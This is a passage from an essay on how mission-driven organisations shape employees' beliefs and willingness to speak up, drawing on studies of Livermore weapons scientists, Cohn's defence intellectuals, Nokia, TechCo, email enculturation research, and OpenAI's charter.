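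Often the work is urgent but the exact deadline is arbitrary. Data General was losing customers to the VAX, so each month of delay probably hurt its business, but missing the April deadline would have had no special consequence. Staff can test whether a deadline is arbitrary by looking at what happened after the last one was missed. The test is harder to apply when firms are racing each other, as AI companies are, because each firm's hurry gives the others a reason to hurry.

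An invented deadline can also become real once a company makes commitments that depend on it. In January 1984 the Macintosh programmers asked for two more weeks, and Jobs refused. Apple had already arranged the launch and the advertising, so a delay would have been costly. The Walgreens deadline became real for Theranos in the same way, because the company had made promises and taken money based on them. But a delay would have hurt Theranos, not patients, who could have gone on using ordinary laboratories.

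How leaders treat bad news is also evidence of whether the urgency is real. If time is really short, they need to hear about faults early enough to fix them. A leader who uses urgency to silence reports of faults is probably protecting something other than the schedule. This sign can mislead, since NASA had a genuine rival and its staff still failed to stop before the fire.

Even so, Apple and Theranos would have been hard to tell apart from the inside. An engineer at either company could see missed dates, secrecy, sceptical experts and a young founder who had left college and refused to accept that something was impossible. Holmes encouraged the comparison by dressing like Jobs and hiring people from Apple. An employee who stayed at Theranos because doubters had been wrong about Apple was reasoning from a real case, but one that was more famous than the many cases in which confident founders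 failed.

The evidence employees had also depended on where they worked. A Macintosh programmer could switch on a prototype and see what it did that week. Theranos isolated its departments from one another, so an engineer whose part failed could assume that others had solved the rest. Nobody at either firm could be sure what the product would do in two years, but Cheung and Shultz did not need to predict that. Theranos was already sending results to patients, and they could see the device failing its checks.

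## Livermore: how weapons scientists came to think and talk about their work

Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, in California, is a government laboratory, not a firm, and its scientists design nuclear weapons. The anthropologist Hugh Gusterson lived among them for about two years, and his *Nuclear Rites* (1996) is the closest ethnography of a technical staff whose shared mission justifies building something they agree is dangerous. Livermore's scientists had a harder time proving that their work succeeded than anyone at Apple or Theranos. They could check whether a bomb exploded as they had predicted, but the bombs were meant to prevent a war, and no experiment could show that they did.

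### An activist among weapons designers

In the early 1980s Gusterson worked in San Francisco for the nuclear freeze campaign, which wanted to halt the arms race. In *Finding Rich Fodder in Nuclear Scientists*, he tells Dreifus (2002) that the campaign sent him to a high school to debate a Livermore weapons designer, Tom Ramos, and that he was shocked to find he liked him. He later gave up his plan for doctoral fieldwork in Africa and moved to Livermore in 1987. In the Institute for Advanced Study's *How Do You Know a Nuclear Weapon Works If You Can't Test It?*, he writes that the laboratory was then on the defensive. Police had arrested more than a thousand protesters at its gates in 1982, and pressure for a ban on nuclear tests was growing.

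Gusterson had no security clearance, so he could not go beyond the cafeteria. In a talk, *Who Are Nuclear Weapons Scientists?*, he explains that he started with one designer, who spent three hours telling him his life story and offered him the names of five colleagues, who referred him to others. He also shared houses with three people who worked at the laboratory, attended local churches, joined the laboratory's basketball and baseball teams and spent a lot of time in bars.

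Yee (1998), reviewing *Nuclear Rites*, points out that secrecy forced Gusterson to rely more on interviews than on participant observation. Gusterson knew how designers talked about their work at home or over lunch, but he could not watch them argue about a warhead, as Kunda had watched engineers argue about schedules. Because scientists referred him to their colleagues, he probably also met few who were isolated or had left unhappily. To his credit, he printed fourteen pages of comments on the book by nine of the people in it.

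### Why people took the job

Gusterson had expected conservative Republicans, but more of the scientists he got to know were liberals. Some had protested against the Vietnam War or been active in the civil rights movement. When he asked why they had come to Livermore, they talked about the relaxed atmosphere, the teamwork, the supercomputers and the lasers, and seldom mentioned politics. A professor who had trained several weapons scientists told him that the kinder, gentler students went to the laboratories, while the cut-throat ones became professors. *At Peace With The Bomb*, an article by a theoretical physicist who had worked at Livermore since 1957, adds high pay, job security and generous pensions.

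A few did have a political or moral reason. Gusterson's first informant had escaped from North Korea and wanted to fight communism. Another scientist had protested the Vietnam War as a student and then graduated when jobs in physics were scarce. He reasoned that any conventional weapons he designed would kill people, whereas nuclear weapons would save lives by strengthening deterrence.

Deterrence is the theory that no country will launch a nuclear attack if it expects a devastating reply. Most moral reasoning about the work at Livermore rested on this premise, which makes it a clear case of premise control. If the weapons keep the peace only while enemies believe they will work, a designer who makes a warhead more reliable is protecting people. The premise suited people with very different politics. A conservative could see a warhead as a check on the Soviet Union. "Sylvia", a weapons scientist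 whom Gusterson described in a 1995 chapter, considered herself a feminist and, according to a summary from McMaster University, felt that she was protecting children.

Gusterson asked the scientists whether anyone would ever use their weapons, and they told him of course not. That answer is more certain than deterrence theory justifies. Deterrence works only if the enemy thinks retaliation is possible, and a country that has prepared to carry out a threat may one day do so.

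### Secrecy at work and at home

New scientists needed a "Q clearance", a government permit to see secret material. Gusterson saw getting one as a rite of passage, in which investigators looked into a newcomer's life and the laboratory then admitted her to its secrets. *Working with Secrets*, from LASG, a disarmament group in New Mexico, reprints the passage in which he calls secrecy an "anvil" for forging the identity of new weapons scientists. He argued that secrecy set them apart as a privileged and somewhat isolated elite, made them loyal to the group and led them to watch their own behavior, with some avoiding peace activists' meetings. But he noted that the laboratory applied its rules unevenly and that scientists interpreted them differently.

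Secrecy created solidarity partly by cutting off other sources of sympathy. A designer who had a triumph or a terrible week could not describe it to his family, so only colleagues could congratulate or console him. MIT Technology Review's *Inside the Bomb Factory* (1997) reports that one wife first learned what her husband was working on when she sat in on his interview with Gusterson. Gusterson told Caldicott, a physician and anti-nuclear campaigner, in a 2008 interview that other wives called themselves "science widows".

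Secrecy also made people harder to correct. Debra Rosenthal, who studied the weapons laboratories at Los Alamos and Sandia in New Mexico, met a young designer who complained that nobody outside his group reviewed its work, so people could do it very badly without anyone knowing. Scientists also found it difficult to leave because they could not list classified projects on a public résumé. One experienced Livermore designer told the Los Angeles Times (1994) that about all he could tell an employer was "I worked on bombs." Some scientists who seemed loyal may therefore have stayed because they had no other offers. The laboratory also had an obvious reason for secrecy unrelated to moulding its staff, which was to stop other countries from copying its designs.

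The scientists joked a good deal. When Gusterson presented his research, one hydrogen bomb designer came in a loincloth, carrying a goat's head with a rattle inside, and shook it whenever Gusterson made a point. Gusterson took this as a satire on anthropologists and their primitive tribes. An engineer at Los Alamos who had overcome her reservations about weapons work called herself "Attila the Hun in an Itty-Bitty Body" to describe her conservative outlook, according to LASG's *Personal Ambivalence*. Neither joke was about deterrence, though two jokes are too few to show that the subject was off limits. Engineers at DEC made fun of the company's own slogans.

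### The test as a rite of passage

Livermore's main product was the nuclear test, since other sites manufactured the weapons. Designers competed to propose new ideas, such as a lighter warhead or one that got more explosive power from less plutonium, and review committees chose a few. A designer whose idea was chosen might spend eighteen months preparing for the test. In the last weeks before it, people worked seventy or eighty hours a week, and some slept on cots in their offices.

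At the Nevada test site, workers lowered the bomb, which everyone called "the device", into a deep hole with instruments that would take readings in the instant before the explosion vaporised them. They filled in the hole, and the scientists sat in a control room and watched needles flicker. Within hours the ground usually collapsed into a crater, and some designers still liked to go back and look at theirs. After a test people felt a letdown, much as others do after finishing a dissertation. By the late 1980s a test could cost $50 million, and there were about eighteen a year.

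Newcomers served as apprentices until they got a test of their own, so the test also established who counted as a real designer. Gusterson thought designers felt in control of the bomb when they predicted what it would do and saw the prediction come true. He called this a "symbolic simulation" of deterrence, because the scientists' confidence that they could control the device carried over into confidence that governments could control the weapons.

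If he is right, the scientists were making a mistake, because a successful test is evidence about physics, not about what a frightened president would do. But this was his own inference, and it is hard to check because he described the process as happening at "a deep unconscious level". He also acknowledged that scientists simply like doing experiments.

Underground tests gave designers little sense of what an explosion does to a body. Gusterson compared three scientists who had seen earlier tests above ground. One described the blast as impressive and interesting. Another found it stunning but felt a heaviness that left him with lasting misgivings. The third crouched in terror and wet himself, and eventually stopped working on weapons. They evidently drew different lessons from what they saw, so making designers watch an explosion would not have settled the question for all of them.

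### What was settled and what stayed open

Gusterson asked each scientist about the ethics of the work. They repeatedly told him he was lucky to be talking to them, because they thought about it and their colleagues did not. He concluded that many people were thinking about ethics, but that the laboratory gave them no place to do so together. Rosenthal reported that the ethics of the work never came up in conversation at the New Mexico laboratories, and she criticised scientists for failing to question it. Donald King, a laboratory administrator who quit and joined the anti-nuclear movement, thought most employees had taken the job for the pay and never given its morality much thought. LASG reprints both opinions from Gusterson's book.

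These accounts can be reconciled. When nobody raises a subject at work, each person may take the others' silence for indifference, and so may a visitor. If this happened at Livermore, scientists could have thought about the ethics of the bomb but seldom felt able to discuss it, even though nobody had forbidden it. Still, an anthropologist who asks about ethics gives people a reason to seem more thoughtful than their colleagues.

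When the scientists reflected privately on their work, they mostly started from shared assumptions. They took it as settled that the weapons prevented war, and most of them thought Western countries were stable and rational enough to have such weapons, while countries such as Iran and North Korea were not. They didn't always know facts that might have led them to question these assumptions. In the late 1980s, most of the laboratory staff Gusterson met did not know that the United States had promised, in Article 6 of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, to negotiate an end to the arms race. One designer told him flatly that he was wrong, so Gusterson mailed him a copy of the treaty.

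The scientists could still disagree about much else, including party politics, the environment and religion. Between 70% and 75% of those Gusterson interviewed were active Christians, mostly Catholics, Methodists, Episcopalians and members of other moderate denominations, and they saw little conflict between their faith and their work. *Anthropologist explores weapons-science culture* (MIT News, 1996) reports that some suffered when churches in the area attacked the laboratory in the 1980s. But Yee notes that the churches in Livermore itself took a very different position from their national organisations, so a believer could find support close to home. Gusterson also met a few evangelicals who believed that their work was part of God's plan to dissolve the Earth in fire. They worked on the same bombs as colleagues who believed the weapons would never be used, a belief they can hardly have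 shared.

In the late 1980s Livermore's managers insisted that they could not guarantee ageing weapons without testing them, but this belief turned out to be far less settled than it had seemed. The United States held its last test in 1992. At a meeting in May 1993, when the energy secretary was unconvinced that more tests were needed, one laboratory director offered to keep the weapons reliable without tests if the laboratories received as much money as before. The laboratories got the money, along with new lasers and supercomputers, and within a decade Livermore had built an internal consensus that it could guarantee the weapons without testing them.

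The new equipment may have justified some of this change, although older designers told Gusterson that nothing could really replace a live test. But people at Livermore stopped believing in testing once that belief no longer protected their work, and kept their belief in deterrence, which still protected it. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Voices of deterrence* (2024) repeats the argument that a strong enough force will never need to fire a shot.

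### Carol Cohn learns the language

Carol Cohn studied the "defence intellectuals", civilians who worked out how the United States should use the weapons that Gusterson's designers built, either to deter an enemy or to fight if deterrence failed. They moved between government, universities and think tanks. *Sex and Death in the Rational World of Defense Intellectuals* (Cohn, 1987) describes a two-week workshop in 1984 for 48 college teachers, ten of them women. Cohn was so puzzled that people could talk calmly about nuclear war that she stayed for a year at the university centre that ran the workshop. She attended lectures, talked with analysts and interviewed graduate students at the beginning, middle and end of their training.

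Cohn liked many of the analysts, who struck her as charming, humorous and decent, but their vocabulary shocked her. "Clean bombs" released more of their energy as blast and less as radiation. An attack on cities was a "countervalue attack" and dead civilians were "collateral damage". A "surgically clean" strike would hit only weapons and command centres, but official American estimates of its death toll ranged from two million to fifty million. The analysts also used a lot of sexual imagery, and homely words such as "footprint" for the pattern in which warheads land. On a nuclear submarine, an officer invited the visitors to reach through a hole and "pat the missile". Cohn noted that people pat things that are small and harmless. She warned against inferring individuals' motives from such images, and was more interested in how the images made the work bearable.

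Then she learned to speak the language herself and found it fun. The acronyms were quick and racy, and using them made her feel she belonged among people who knew secrets. Nuclear war frightened her less the more she talked this way. She thought that concentrating on the words distracted her from what they referred to, and that mastering them felt like mastering the weapons. The vocabulary also put her in the position of someone planning a nuclear attack, never a victim.

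For a while she tried to ask her questions in plain English. The analysts treated her as ignorant or simple-minded, however well informed her questions were, so she gave up and talked about "escalation dominance" like everyone else. She then got long, serious answers but could no longer express what she cared about. Anyone who said "peace" sounded like a soft-headed activist. The nearest respectable term was "strategic stability", meaning a balance of weapons that gives neither side a reason to strike first.

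Suppose each side has 100 missiles with one warhead apiece, and it takes two warheads to destroy a missile in its silo. A side that fires all its missiles destroys 50 and has none left, while the other side still has 50. Cohn quotes a columnist who concluded from such reasoning that the aggressor "ends up worse off than the aggressed". If each missile carries ten warheads, however, an attacker can destroy all 100 enemy missiles with 20 of its own and keep 80. Analysts therefore call the first arrangement stable and the second unstable.

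Cohn was appalled that anyone could call the attacker worse off when the other country lay in ruins. The calculation behind that claim counts only missiles. A strategist could answer that this is deliberate, because the aim is to identify weapons that would tempt a leader to start a war, and banning them might save millions of lives. But people who spend all day comparing arsenals may stop asking whether to have them. When Cohn raised such questions, the analysts said these were separate matters outside their expertise, though they did not call the questions invalid.

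She noticed this happening to her. She could go for days without thinking about the people a nuclear war would burn. She would get excited about a new strategic argument against using nuclear weapons first, then realise with horror that she had forgotten the moral one. Sometimes she worked hard to find what two rival proposals had in common, then recognised it as something she had known before she arrived.

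### How far a vocabulary limits thought

Cohn did step back, usually after a day or two, and later wrote a fierce criticism of the whole field. The vocabulary had therefore not made any thought impossible for her, but it had changed which thoughts came easily. That can matter a great deal to someone who works full days and has no plan to write an article. Part of what she describes was also a limit on speech. She gave up plain English because people patronised her when she used it, and different words would not have stopped them.

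Her evidence is mainly her account of her own thinking, and she already regarded the arms race as deeply destructive. Any technical training may have the same effect. Surgeons also talk about patients in abstract terms, and most of us want them to think about arteries during an operation. But surgeons meet their patients afterwards, and the analysts had no comparable reminder of the people involved.

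Gusterson's experience supports hers on one point. He had nightmares about nuclear war before he moved to Livermore, but they stopped after he had spent years among the scientists. He told Caldicott in 2008 that he did not really support the laboratories' mission. MIT News gave the impression that he had come to see the work as "important and honorable", but the sentence it quoted from his book describes Ramos's beliefs. Both observers lost much of their fear but kept their opinions. *Nuclear Rites* argues that the laboratory moulds its scientists' fears and excitements, which a survey of opinions would miss, as well as their beliefs.

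Cohn also doubted that the language drove policy. She suspected strategists mostly used it to justify decisions governments had made for other reasons. Money and influence are one alternative explanation. According to Matias (2026), the historian Benjamin Wilson argues in his book *Strange Stability* that Cold War experts gained both by advising the government. If interests explain the decisions, a different vocabulary would do little to change policy.

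Cohn's article has since become part of the training it criticised, so some newcomers to the field now learn the language together with a warning about it. Larkin (2025), in *The Rational World of Defense Intellectuals—Revisited*, explores how the article shaped her own career. Musgrave, in *Reading Carol Cohn in Tehran*, shares the notes he uses to teach it in a course on nuclear weapons.

### Deterrence, and the protesters' own culture

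Explaining how scientists came to believe in deterrence does not show that they were wrong. They could point out that the United States and the Soviet Union never fought each other directly in over forty years of bitter rivalry, and that giving up the weapons while the other side kept them might have been more dangerous than building them.

But the long peace is weaker evidence for the scientists' view than they thought. If the risk of nuclear war were 1% a year, the chance of getting through forty years without one would still be about 67%. A designer could spend a whole career without seeing a nuclear war, whether the weapons made one impossible or merely unlikely. This is a reason to doubt "never", but it does not refute deterrence, because the risk might have been higher without the weapons.

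MIT Technology Review's reviewer, who had written books about nuclear workers and peace activists, wanted Gusterson to take a position on this. He complained that Gusterson wrote as if there were only "competing regimes of truth". The reviewer thought it was possible to respect the designers and still judge what they did. The complaint is fair, but Gusterson's restraint probably made his account of the scientists more accurate, and readers can judge the work themselves.

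Gusterson also studied the protesters and concluded that they resembled the scientists in surprising ways. Both groups learned how to manage the feeling that their own bodies were vulnerable, which scientists suppressed and activists cultivated. Doctors such as Caldicott helped activists do this by describing in detail what a bomb would do to a city, and their medical expertise gave the movement some of the authority that physics gave the laboratory. Gusterson's nightmares may therefore have been influenced by the people around him as much as his later calm was. The reviewer objected that this account makes activists sound too frightened. Those he had interviewed said they were motivated by responsibility for the world they would leave behind, not fear of their own deaths. But that responsibility is also a shared mission, and a Livermore scientist might have described her own mission in nearly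 the same words.

### Dissenters

Some people at the laboratories did object. The physicist who wrote *At Peace With The Bomb* criticised his colleagues' reasoning in a national magazine. Ray Kidder, a veteran Livermore designer, wrote a report for Congress arguing that the country could keep its weapons reliable without testing, while the laboratory's managers insisted it could not. Gusterson describes him as the only public dissenter on this question inside the laboratory. In 1993 the energy secretary invited him to debate the managers in front of her, and his side won. Years later he also opposed the expensive programme that had replaced the tests.

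Ray Kidder had advantages that a newcomer would have lacked, including a long record as a designer and his own work on laser fusion. His objection also fitted the way the laboratory talked about its work. He accepted that the weapons had to be reliable and disagreed about how to ensure this, so his colleagues could answer him as one expert to another. King objected to the work itself, and did so after he had left.

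## Speaking up and staying silent inside technology firms

Ray Kidder could contradict Livermore's managers because he was a senior designer and argued on their terms. Most people in technology firms have less standing, and many keep quiet even though nobody has threatened them. Researchers use the term "voice" for raising a concern, an objection or an idea at work, and much of their work is about why people stay silent.

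### Rules nobody had to announce

The management scholars James Detert and Amy Edmondson interviewed more than 230 employees of a large multinational high-technology company, from every level, region and function. They asked employees about times they had spoken up to someone above them and times they had not. Edmondson recalls in HR Magazine's *The importance of psychological safety* that employees had held back good ideas as well as bad news. Fear of punishment does not obviously explain why they held back good ideas, since few managers punish people for suggesting improvements.

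Detert and Edmondson (2011), in *Implicit Voice Theories*, attributed much of this silence to beliefs that people took for granted about when speaking up is risky or inappropriate. From the pages' *Implicit voice theories* (2012), a blogger's summary of the paper, lists five such rules, which in plain words are:

- The boss identifies with the way things are done now and will take a suggestion as criticism.
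- You need solid data or a solution before you speak.
- Don't go over your boss's head.
- Don't embarrass the boss in front of others.
- Speaking up will hurt your career.

These rules could have silenced Tom, the engineer in the invented ambulance company, even if he had never seen colleagues shun someone who proposed a delay. He suspects a problem but has no measurements, so he thinks it is too early to speak. The release meeting is too public, and his manager's manager is off limits. Each rule is reasonable, since vague complaints waste time and public criticism can humiliate people. But together they mean Tom can raise the problem only in private with his own boss, and only after finishing an analysis he was given no time to do.

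Detert and Edmondson followed the interviews with three survey studies. The first examined whether the beliefs were held more widely. The other two developed questionnaires for the five rules and found that people's answers helped explain silence even after accounting for other factors. It is less certain that the rules cause silence, because someone who has stayed silent may adopt a rule afterwards as an excuse.

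Ragan's *5 reasons employees keep their mouths shut* quotes the paper's observation that people sometimes feel their reluctance to speak up less as fear than as "a sense of inappropriateness". This feeling can limit what people think as well as what they say, because an engineer whose objection feels out of place may drop it before she has worked out whether it is correct.

The firm may not be responsible for these rules. In *Exploring Implicit Voice Theories at Work*, Glassenberg (2012) describes them as beliefs that employees have absorbed from dealing with authority over time, presumably including teachers and earlier bosses. If so, a manager who merely tolerates dissent may still hear none. A friendly supervisor cannot solve the problem alone either. In *Speaking Up to Higher-Ups*, Detert and Treviño (2010) concluded from 89 interviews in four units of a high-technology multinational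 that leaders at many levels, up to senior managers, affect whether employees think they can speak up.

### Nokia: software that was always nearly ready

Managers at the Finnish phone maker Nokia had more immediate reasons for silence. In 2007 Nokia made about half of the smartphones sold worldwide. By 2010 its share had fallen to about a third, and in 2011 the company turned to Microsoft for its smartphone software. *Distributed Attention and Shared Emotions in the Innovation Process* (Vuori and Huy, 2016) tries to explain this decline through 76 interviews with top managers, middle managers, engineers and outside experts.

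According to INSEAD Knowledge's *Who Killed Nokia?*, Nokia's leaders had good specifications of the iPhone about a year before its launch, although executives usually blame Nokia's fall on inferior technology, complacency or leaders who did not see the iPhone coming. The chief executive kept pressing for a touch screen, but middle managers knew that Symbian, the operating system on Nokia's smartphones, could not do what he wanted in the time he allowed.

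Top managers feared competitors and investors. They pressed middle managers to hurry without telling them how serious the threat was, partly because they worried that admitting Symbian's weakness would damage sales and morale. Middle managers mainly feared their superiors and one another. The chairman, who had run the company until 2006, was notorious for shouting at people in front of their colleagues. Another executive once pounded a table so hard that fruit flew off it. Most of the people Vuori and Huy interviewed had experienced this behaviour or heard stories about it.

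When top managers set an impossible date, software managers typically raised a concern, came under more pressure and then agreed. A manager who kept objecting lost some of his responsibilities, because someone else always promised to meet the date. As the work fell behind, people began to hide the delays. One interviewee remembered a supervisor telling staff to move the data points on a chart to the right before he showed it to executives. Another unit kept quiet about its delay because it expected a different unit to slip first and give it an excuse to ask for six more weeks. Top managers had little expertise in software, so they could not tell from a demonstration how much work was left.

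One top manager explained how this affected planning. Phones came out a year or two late, but in meetings people always described them as a month or two from completion. Nobody started improvements that would take six months, because they seemed likely to delay a nearly finished product. Nokia kept patching Symbian instead. In 2009 it launched the N97 to beat the iPhone, but the phone worked very badly, and its failure surprised top managers.

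Fear limited what Nokia's middle managers could say about the company's software, but they could still talk about the delays with one another. They even discussed openly whether there was any point in telling top managers. Yet pride and a narrow view of the market seem to have kept many of them from seriously considering that the iPhone might be better than Nokia's phones. They thought it was a bad phone because it lacked 3G, the faster mobile network of the time, and a Nokia executive had made the same criticism in public.

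A few people did confront top managers. One was a software leader with more than 15 years at Nokia, several important inventions and a personal fortune. Like Ray Kidder, he was secure enough to be direct, but Nokia's leaders sidelined him. Other interviewees wished they had been braver. MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Courage to Be Candid* reports that the more courageous people think an act is, the less often it happens, so managers at a company that depends on bravery will probably hear little bad news.

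Vuori and Huy conducted their interviews between 2012 and 2014, when everyone knew that Nokia had lost. Managers may have found it easier to say that they had been afraid than that they had been wrong. To limit this problem, Vuori and Huy asked about particular events and found some documents from the period that also mentioned fear. They also sent a summary of their findings to 331 people who had been managers at the time. Of the 37 who replied, 34 agreed with the findings, but most of those who didn't reply may have had no strong opinion or no wish to argue.

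Ambition could also explain some of the false reports. Nokia gave resources to the teams that promised the most, so even managers who were not afraid had reason to exaggerate. Some interviewees denied that their behavior was calculated. One knew hiding a problem would hurt more later, and compared it to putting off a visit to the dentist.

Vuori and Huy do not claim that fear alone caused Nokia's decline. They point out that Steve Jobs also frightened people at Apple, but he knew the technology too well to be easily misled about it. Fear was probably more damaging at Nokia because its leaders could not check what frightened people told them.

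Nokia's top managers had also been keeping opinions to themselves. Aalto University's *Nokia had to weed out a culture of fear* describes later research in which Vuori and Huy found that a new board, appointed in 2012, got them to speak up. Nokia then sold its phone business to Microsoft. The finding suggests that a change of leadership can get people to voice suppressed views fairly quickly, though a company in crisis may also have less to lose from hearing them.

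### TechCo: the right to speak and the right to decide

Many people at Nokia suspected the company of reading their email and kept their real feelings out of it. At TechCo, staff criticised executives in writing where the whole company could see it. TechCo is a pseudonym for a fast-growing firm that the sociologist Catherine Turco studied for ten months and described in *The Conversational Firm* (2016). A review published by the London School of Economics describes how the most junior employees commented on executives' posts and proposals on the firm's wiki, an internal website where anyone could write, and how senior people replied.

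This practice broke at least two of Detert and Edmondson's rules, because a junior employee who criticised a proposal on the wiki went over her boss's head and might embarrass him in public. TechCo had therefore normalised behaviour that employees elsewhere considered obviously improper. Its employees could write their criticism down directly, whereas engineers at DEC had often phrased theirs as a joke.

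Turco distinguished the right to speak from the right to decide. In many companies, people with little authority over a decision also have little chance to comment on it. TechCo gave everyone the right to comment but left decisions with its executives, who could post a plan, read many objections and proceed anyway. Employees generally understood this and were happy with it. One told Turco that decisions should ideally come from the top, after people at every level had given their input.

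Open talk at TechCo let executives learn of objections that Nokia's leaders would never have heard, and let employees see that others shared their doubts. Turco thought it made the workforce more engaged and helped the firm adapt, although TechCo still needed some of the bureaucracy it had hoped to avoid. The number of comments on a wiki is poor evidence that employees had influence, and a list of decisions that executives reversed after staff objected would be better, especially if it included decisions the executives had cared about.

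Turco suggests that employees accepted the arrangement because many were middle-class millennials, who grew up voicing opinions online but also had highly structured childhoods. A simpler explanation, which would apply at any age, is that someone has to choose between incompatible proposals, and most people would rather be heard and lose than sit through endless meetings. A sceptic could reply that being heard makes employees accept decisions they would otherwise have resisted, though both could be true of the same employee.

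The effect of speaking up also depends on who is listening. In a field study, Burris and colleagues (2022), in *Agency to implement voice*, found that the link between employees' voice and their own performance varied with whether they spoke to a boss or a peer, and with how competent that person was. A second study indicated that competent managers help carry out ideas through the resources they control, and competent peers through their ability to act. A complaint on a wiki about a faulty tool may reach a colleague who can fix it, but a complaint about the company's strategy needs an executive who is willing to change it, however many colleagues agree.

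TechCo also owned the wiki and could have closed it or restricted the topics discussed there, just as an employer can limit speech by contract. Employees could speak freely partly because executives still wanted them to.

### What email can show about fitting in

A newcomer has to work out whether her firm is more like Nokia or TechCo, and her writing may change as she learns its norms. *Enculturation Trajectories* (Srivastava, Goldberg and colleagues, 2018) looked for this change in 10.24 million internal emails from 601 full-time employees of a mid-sized American technology firm between 2009 and 2014.

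The researchers measured the style of the emails and tried to ignore their subject. Two engineers who are discussing the same fault will use the same technical terms, but one may swear and the other may not. For each employee in each month, the researchers took four steps:

1. They sorted the words in the emails she sent into 64 categories, such as swear words, negations and words about family, and calculated each category's share of the total.
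2. They did the same for the emails she received from colleagues.
3. They calculated how far the two sets of shares diverged, on a scale from 0 for identical to 1 for no overlap.
4. They took the negative logarithm of that number, so that a higher score meant a closer match.

This invented example uses only two of the categories in the study's *Supplementary Materials*, "we, us, our" and "I, me, mine". Of these words in the emails Ana receives, 80% are "we" words and 20% are "I" words. In the emails she writes, the shares are 70% and 30%, so the averages are 75% and 25%. For each category, the calculation divides Ana's share by the average, takes the base-2 logarithm and multiplies it by her share. The results, −0.070 and 0.079, add up to about 0.009. The same calculation for the emails she receives gives about 0.010. The divergence is the mean of these two sums, just under 0.01, and its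 negative natural logarithm gives Ana a score of about 4.6. Ben receives the same mixture but writes 20% "we" words and 80% "I" words, so his divergence is 0.28 and his score is 1.3.

An ordinary employee whose score was near the top had an estimated 48% chance of becoming a manager within three years, compared with about 32% for someone in the middle and 18% for someone near the bottom. An employee near the bottom had an estimated 46% chance of being dismissed within three years, four times the chance for someone in the middle.

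People who stayed at the firm generally came to match their colleagues' language more closely over time. Those whom the firm later dismissed failed to adapt from the start. Those who later resigned had adapted as well as anyone at first, but about halfway through their time at the firm their language began to diverge from their colleagues'. Newcomers' scores varied widely, even though the firm tried hard to hire people who fitted its culture. Newcomers who started with a poor match but adapted quickly were less likely to be dismissed than those who started with a good match and did not adapt.

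These results come from one firm, and the main analysis of departures covers only 68 dismissals and 56 resignations. Srivastava and colleagues cannot determine what caused the patterns. Coworkers may have rejected people whose style differed from theirs, or people who were already doing badly may have lost touch with coworkers and stopped picking up their style. The score also does not show who adapted to whom, so a rising employee might match her coworkers partly because they had begun to imitate her.

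The score also does not measure agreement. In this firm, swear words accounted for more of the variation between employees than any other category, followed by words about religion and family. An engineer could argue against every product the firm made and still score highly if she used the same style of language as her colleagues. The dismissed employees were therefore not necessarily dissenters.

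Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge that some people put on a facade. They expect this to be so tiring that people eventually change their minds or leave, which would fit the drift in language before resignations. But they cannot tell from the emails they studied what anyone believed. In later research, Richard Lu, Jennifer Chatman, Goldberg and Srivastava combined email with surveys to separate sharing a firm's values from accurately perceiving its culture. Accurate perception was associated with matching colleagues' language, while shared values were associated with staying at the firm. People can evidently learn to sound like their colleagues by observing them well, without adopting their values.

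Carol Cohn learned to talk like the nuclear strategists she spent time among, and they would have been wrong to judge her beliefs by her fluency. Managers at a firm with a strong mission have the same difficulty judging the beliefs of a new employee who, after six months, talks about the mission as her colleagues do. She may have come to believe in it, she may have believed in it before she applied, or she may only have picked up the way her colleagues talk.

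## OpenAI: a company built around a charter

New employees usually learn a firm's mission from the way their colleagues talk, but OpenAI also gives them a short written charter. The company published it in April 2018, when it was a nonprofit laboratory a little over two years old. The charter states OpenAI's mission as ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI) "benefits all of humanity". Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Ilya Sutskever, Greg Brockman and others had founded the laboratory because they believed AI could become the most powerful, and perhaps the most dangerous, invention in history.

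### The premises in the charter

OpenAI defined AGI in its charter as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. It also said that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". A fiduciary duty is a trustee's duty to put someone else's interests first, so staff were to think of themselves as trustees for everybody.

The charter's sentence about technical leadership probably matters most for daily work. OpenAI argued that it had to be at the cutting edge of AI because policy work and safety advocacy alone would not be enough. A researcher who accepts this can conclude without a manager's prompting that a more capable model serves humanity. This is premise control, although OpenAI stated the premise openly, which makes it easier to dispute.

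Someone who wanted the company to slow down could also quote the charter. In it, OpenAI worried that the last stage of AGI development would become a race that left no time for safety precautions. It promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the project succeeding within two years. But somebody has to decide whether a rival is value-aligned, and the charter left the details to case-by-case agreements.

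The goal was also less definite than it looked. In Big Think's *The chaos inside OpenAI*, the journalist Karen Hao recalls a joke from the early days that every employee would define AGI differently. Deterrence suited both conservatives and liberals at Livermore, and a loosely defined AGI may similarly have let people with different hopes work on the same models.

In its 2016 and 2017 tax filings, OpenAI described its work as "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" and said it wanted to share its plans and capabilities openly (Fortune, 2026). By the time of the charter, it expected to need substantial resources and to publish less of its research for safety and security reasons.

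The company later added a list of values for applicants. OpenAI's *Develop safe, beneficial AI systems* includes "Humanity first", "Feel the AGI" and "Ship joy" among these values, and "Intense focus" among the operating principles. Under "Act with humility", OpenAI tells staff to stay open to being wrong. DEC's manual also combined enthusiasm with permission to disagree, but DEC never told engineers that they were working for humanity.

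### The charter in pay and promotion

For *The Messy, Secretive Reality behind OpenAI's Bid to Save the World*, Hao (2020) spent three days at OpenAI's office and interviewed nearly three dozen people, including current and former employees. Hao reported that employees voted every year on when AGI would arrive, and that most saw the vote as a fun way to bond. Their estimates differed widely, but half the laboratory thought AGI was likely within 15 years. Staff could evidently disagree openly about the date, but a vote on when AGI will arrive is less likely to start an argument about whether anyone should build it.

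The Next Web's *OpenAI’s flagging techno-utopianianism exposes tensions between business and public benefits* (2020) highlights the religious language in Hao's article. Hao described the charter as so sacred that employees' pay depended on how well they adhered to it, and Brockman, then chief technology officer, recited it "like scripture". Hao's article quotes the expectations for different career levels. Relatively junior employees had to understand and internalise the charter, more senior ones had to ensure their team's projects were consistent with it, and very senior ones had to uphold and improve it and hold others accountable.

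This arrangement combines two of Etzioni's kinds of power, since it attaches a material reward to a moral commitment. A manager can check whether a project fits the charter, but she can only infer from an employee's words and actions whether he has internalised it. An employee who wants a raise therefore has a reason to sound convinced, whether or not he is. But a company that expects senior people to improve the charter and enforce it against colleagues also gives them some licence to object.

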